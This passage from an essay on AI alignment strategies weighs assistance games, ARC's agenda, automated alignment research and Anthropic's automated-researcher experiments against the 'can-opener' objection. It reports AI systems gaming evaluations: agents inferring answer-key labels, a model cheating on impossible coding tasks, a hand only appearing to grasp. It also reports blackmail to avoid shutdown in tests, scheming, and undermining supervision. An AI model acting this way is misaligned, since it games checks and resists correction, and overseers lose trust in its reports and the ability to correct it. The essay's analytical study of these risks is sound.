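For assistance games, the first premise of the can-opener objection holds when the AI is a superintelligence that people cannot correct. It is weaker for a household robot, whose owner can unplug it and try another rule. The second premise also holds, since nobody in the exchange produced a rule they could show to be correct. The third is disputed, because Yudkowsky's concession that the rule is simpler than human values helps Russell's case, but a short rule may still be very hard to find. On the fourth, assistance games provide a way to learn values once the rule is in place, and self-correction might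 repair a faulty rule if the AI starts close enough to the correct one. The objection is fair against anyone who claims that uncertainty alone will make a superintelligence safe, but too strong against research on assistance games, which may find better rules and already explains when an AI would have a reason to defer.

### ARC's list of ingredients

The Alignment Research Center treats the measure as something it still has to find. In a 2026 account by one of its researchers, who does not speak for the whole organisation, ARC hopes to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic by studying how the system works inside. Developers would then train the system to bring that estimate down. The estimate could cover behaviour too rare to have appeared in any test. Besides the scoring function that ARC calls "something to align to" and an optional check that outputs look good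 for the right reasons, the plan needs roughly these ingredients:

- methods for estimating what a network will do from its internal workings, without relying on samples of its behaviour
- tools that find structure in the network as training creates it, and use that structure to improve the estimates
- a way to deal with real-world inputs

The researcher considers "something to align to" the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and finds one idea most plausible: an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. But the AI might then influence that future self to approve of what it did. Preventing this requires distinguishing actions that make the world better from actions that make the user think it is better, which the researcher calls a real technical problem. A simple example is the robotic hand that only appeared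 to grasp the ball.

ARC's plan needs some scoring function, so the first premise holds, though the function may not have to capture everything people want. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, developers need a definition of catastrophe, which may be easier to write than a full account of a good outcome. ARC accepts the second premise by listing the function among the things it needs. The third premise looks doubtful because, even with a perfect scoring function, ARC would still have to work out how to predict a trained network's behaviour from its internals, and most of its research is on that problem. On the fourth premise, ARC has an idea of where to look but hasn't worked out a method, and the researcher expects it will be years before anyone can test one.

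The can-opener objection therefore does not apply to ARC's programme as the researcher presents it, though it would apply to a developer who used ARC's tools and declared an AI system safe without being able to say what the system was aligned to.

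## Proposals that hand the problem to a trustworthy AI

Some developers plan to leave most alignment research to AI systems. They would first build an AI that can do the research, then have it work out how to make its more capable successors safe. The doubtful assumption is that people can rely on the first AI's research.

### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI was already planning to automate alignment research in 2022. The team it announced in July 2023, called Superalignment, was to carry out the plan under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. As they described it in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the plan had four steps:

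1. Train a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", using other AI systems to help people judge work that is hard to evaluate.
2. Check it with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Test those checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch the worst of them.
4. Run the automated researcher on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step.

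Leike gave a shorter version that month in an interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would train the AI researcher and then ask it "to figure out how to align superintelligence". The team's deadline was mid-2027.

OpenAI disclosed the assumptions, warning in a footnote that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. The first three steps of its plan are also a method for getting a trustworthy AI, so a critic has to show that the method would fail.

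The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies still pursue versions of the idea. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would do AI research in general. Some people hope this will bring a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts fear it. Anthropic already has Claude run alignment experiments, and says it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

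### Trusting the first AI, and the ones after it

Mowshowitz asked why OpenAI thought it could align the first AI in the series. In *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, he argued that alignment research takes such broad skill that an AI able to do it could also research how to make AI more capable. Developers would need a system within a narrow range of ability, since a weaker one would be useless and a stronger one might be beyond their control without their noticing. He also expected the automated checks to remove only the problems they could detect, and to train the system to work around the checks.

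He compared the later steps to a game of telephone, in which a whispered message gets more garbled as it passes from player to player. Small flaws in one AI would carry over to the next, and at each step the weaker system would be judging the stronger one.

A longer chain of AIs is less likely to stay trustworthy to the end. Suppose, for illustration, that the first AI is trustworthy and each trustworthy generation has a 90 per cent chance of producing a trustworthy successor. The chance that every successor is trustworthy is 59 per cent after five steps (0.9⁵) and 35 per cent after ten. If people catch and repair half the failures, each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and the figures rise to 77 and 60 per cent. A developer with only a 70 per cent chance of getting the first AI right must multiply all of these figures by 0.7, which lowers the 59 per cent to 41.

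This treats the steps as independent, so that success at one doesn't make success at the next more likely. But real steps would share training methods and blind spots. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 90 per cent chance that the method is sound and works every time, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw that ruins every step. The chain then succeeds 90 per cent of the time, however long it is. But repairs hardly help, because people would have to catch the same flaw at all five steps. If they have a separate 50 per cent chance of catching it at each step, they catch it at all five only about 3 per cent of the time.

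The chance of success may also change from one step to the next. If it starts at 90 per cent and falls by five points at each step, because each new system is harder to check, all five steps succeed 32 per cent of the time. If it rises by two points at each step instead, because each new system is a better researcher, the figure is 73 per cent. Mowshowitz expects things to get worse by default, and doubts that later systems could recover alignment that earlier ones had lost. Leike wants an automated researcher's most urgent job to be making its successor more aligned than itself.

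Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, rejects the plan for reasons other than the can-opener objection, arguing that it could fail even if its assumption held. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) argues that AI will improve unevenly and that many companies will deploy it as it does, so powerful AI will already be in use in dangerous settings by the time anyone has a superhuman safety researcher. Barak also doubts that one brilliant idea will solve alignment. He expects it to take many layers of protection, and people are slow to adopt even well-understood fixes. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying data, in 1996, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020. Barak would devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to safety throughout.

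The writer Michael Dickens thinks he needs no specific argument against the plan, because the companies are admitting that they cannot solve alignment themselves. They don't know how hard it is, and they are relying on an untried technique when failure could be catastrophic. He compares them to engineers who plan a moon landing before anyone has invented metalworking, and who call it progress that their rockets are now oak instead of maple. The comparison assumes that work on current AI helps align superintelligence no more than oak helps build a real rocket, which is the point in dispute. Dickens has a stronger case that the burden of proof falls on the companies. Leike himself has written that developers must always show that a new system is aligned well enough, and cannot leave it to others to show that something has changed since the last one.

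### Honest AI systems that get the answer wrong

An AI could be honest and still do research that misleads people. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the first AI is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden aim. It also sets aside the possibility that the research finds no solution, because developers would then know they had failed. It warns that honest systems and careful people could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous AI is safe.

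In this model, each generation of AI works with human researchers to study the next and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new system, which then helps assess its successor.

These assessments depend on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people reliably recognise buses. Judging what a test on a weak model shows about a much stronger one is harder. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and have to decide how much to infer from the results.

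They also have to combine results that may share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that an AI is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. As an invented example, suppose a safe AI always passes a test and a scheming one passes half the time. If researchers start with even odds and the AI passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every AI passes every test. After the same ten passes, the chance that the AI is scheming is about 9 per cent.

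Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in automated research may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for.
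- Copies of the same model tend to be wrong in the same ways.
- A larger body of research has more hidden connections between its results.
- Some arguments about superintelligence may be too hard for any person to follow.

Science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 led them to abandon it. In alignment, developers might deploy a dangerous AI before anyone found the error.

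Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI systems to do these tasks well. One is to train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, the systems could learn to design better honesty tests by predicting the results of existing ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the systems may learn the wrong lesson, and nobody can check the result directly. The other is scalable oversight, which means helping people judge difficult work, often by splitting it into parts they can check. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't combine uncertain, related answers well. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on questions that only experts can answer.

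Under their argument, the proposals must assume an AI that is not only honest but also reliably right where people cannot check it. They have not measured how often undetected errors would occur. The figures they cite for current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, cover only errors that people found.

### Leike and Carlsmith in defence of the plan

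Leike's (2022) main argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* is that checking research is easier than producing it. He points out that people can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one, and can tell who is winning a football match without playing well themselves. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, an AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time.

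That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Reviewers who agree may also share a mistake, which is what Bowkis and colleagues fear. Leike conceded that the evidence did not prove his principle for alignment research. He noted that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check, and that a malicious AI could hide a flaw in training code by controlling the source of random numbers.

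He had a good reply to the claim that alignment research is too hard to check. If that were true, a human who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, so research by people would face the same problem.

Leike also argued that the first system can be far less capable than a superintelligence. It only has to outperform people in a few areas, and it can work without internet access or long-term memory. It needs to be only "sufficiently aligned" for this job, because people would throw out any work they could not rigorously evaluate. Such a system is easier to get, as long as people can evaluate enough of its work to make progress.

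By January 2026 Leike was more confident. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reported that newer models behaved much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic had also tested whether its models would take harmful actions as agents, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. After some fairly simple training, the rate of such actions in these tests fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

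He called this alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models did. He also admitted that his team had made little progress in 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, which include automated alignment research. But he thought researchers could work around this, because they can measure progress in several areas of alignment and have AI systems try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. Even if people kept the hardest decisions for themselves, automating the engineering would let them do far more. The can-opener objection applies least to this last version, because people would still make the judgements that nobody knows how to automate. It also offers less, since the work could go no faster than people could make those judgements.

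*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) compares two routes to a safe superintelligence. Humans could do all the research themselves, or they could start by building an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building this AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if the first route is possible, the second is too. The second might also work where the first fails, and he expects it to be faster.

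"No harder" allows X to be nearly as hard as the whole problem. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, but grants that others can dispute this. He is most hopeful about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, and less hopeful about conceptual work, which people can often judge only by thinking it through. His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. He thinks the plan has "a real shot" at success, though it could fail because of scheming, poor evaluation or too little time.

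### Anthropic's experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic tested automated alignment research on a small version of the supervision problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model had to learn which of two chat answers people preferred, using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. The weaker model stood in for people, who might one day have to supervise superintelligence.

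"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher and the strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model trained on correct labels 80 per cent, a method that reached 70 per cent would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

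Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method carried over to new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another successful method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, they found no statistically significant improvement.

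The agents also cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the strong model choose it without using the teacher. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed.

The experiment does not test the disputed assumption. Wen and colleagues chose a task with an answer key so that they could measure success and test the methods on fresh data, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that has none. Anthropic acknowledges that "Most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat as this one." But it says that if the agents found methods of weak supervision that worked in general, developers could use them to train AI systems on fuzzier tasks. The failure to improve Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that the agents had not yet found such methods.

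A follow-up in August 2026 more closely resembled a single step in the chain. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit covering ten known problems, including deception and jailbreaks. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72 per cent.

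So a weaker model can improve the measured behaviour of a slightly stronger one. But people chose the ten problems and the audit, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

### Yudkowsky's proposal to enhance humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known critics of the AI companies, has a proposal with a similar structure. He thinks people should stop trying to produce alignment theory directly and instead enhance human intelligence, so that the enhanced humans can solve alignment. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked how he expected them to do it, and whether they would have anything better than clever theory and trials on weaker systems.

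Yudkowsky answered that they could solve it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. He said he had some guesses, but that "any group that still needs my hints should wait and augment harder".

One reader replied that this was OpenAI's plan with humans in place of AI, and that it was worse because people have more ways to control an AI than a human, and fewer objections to doing so. Kosoy's question exposes the same gap, since Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the enhanced humans would succeed. His answer also makes the proposal hard to test, because if any group failed, someone could say it needed more enhancement.

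But enhanced humans might be easier to trust. Carlsmith notes that they might have human-like values by default, whereas developers must work out how to give such values to an AI. He supports careful work on human enhancement, but worries that it would require holding back AI development for longer than people are likely to manage.
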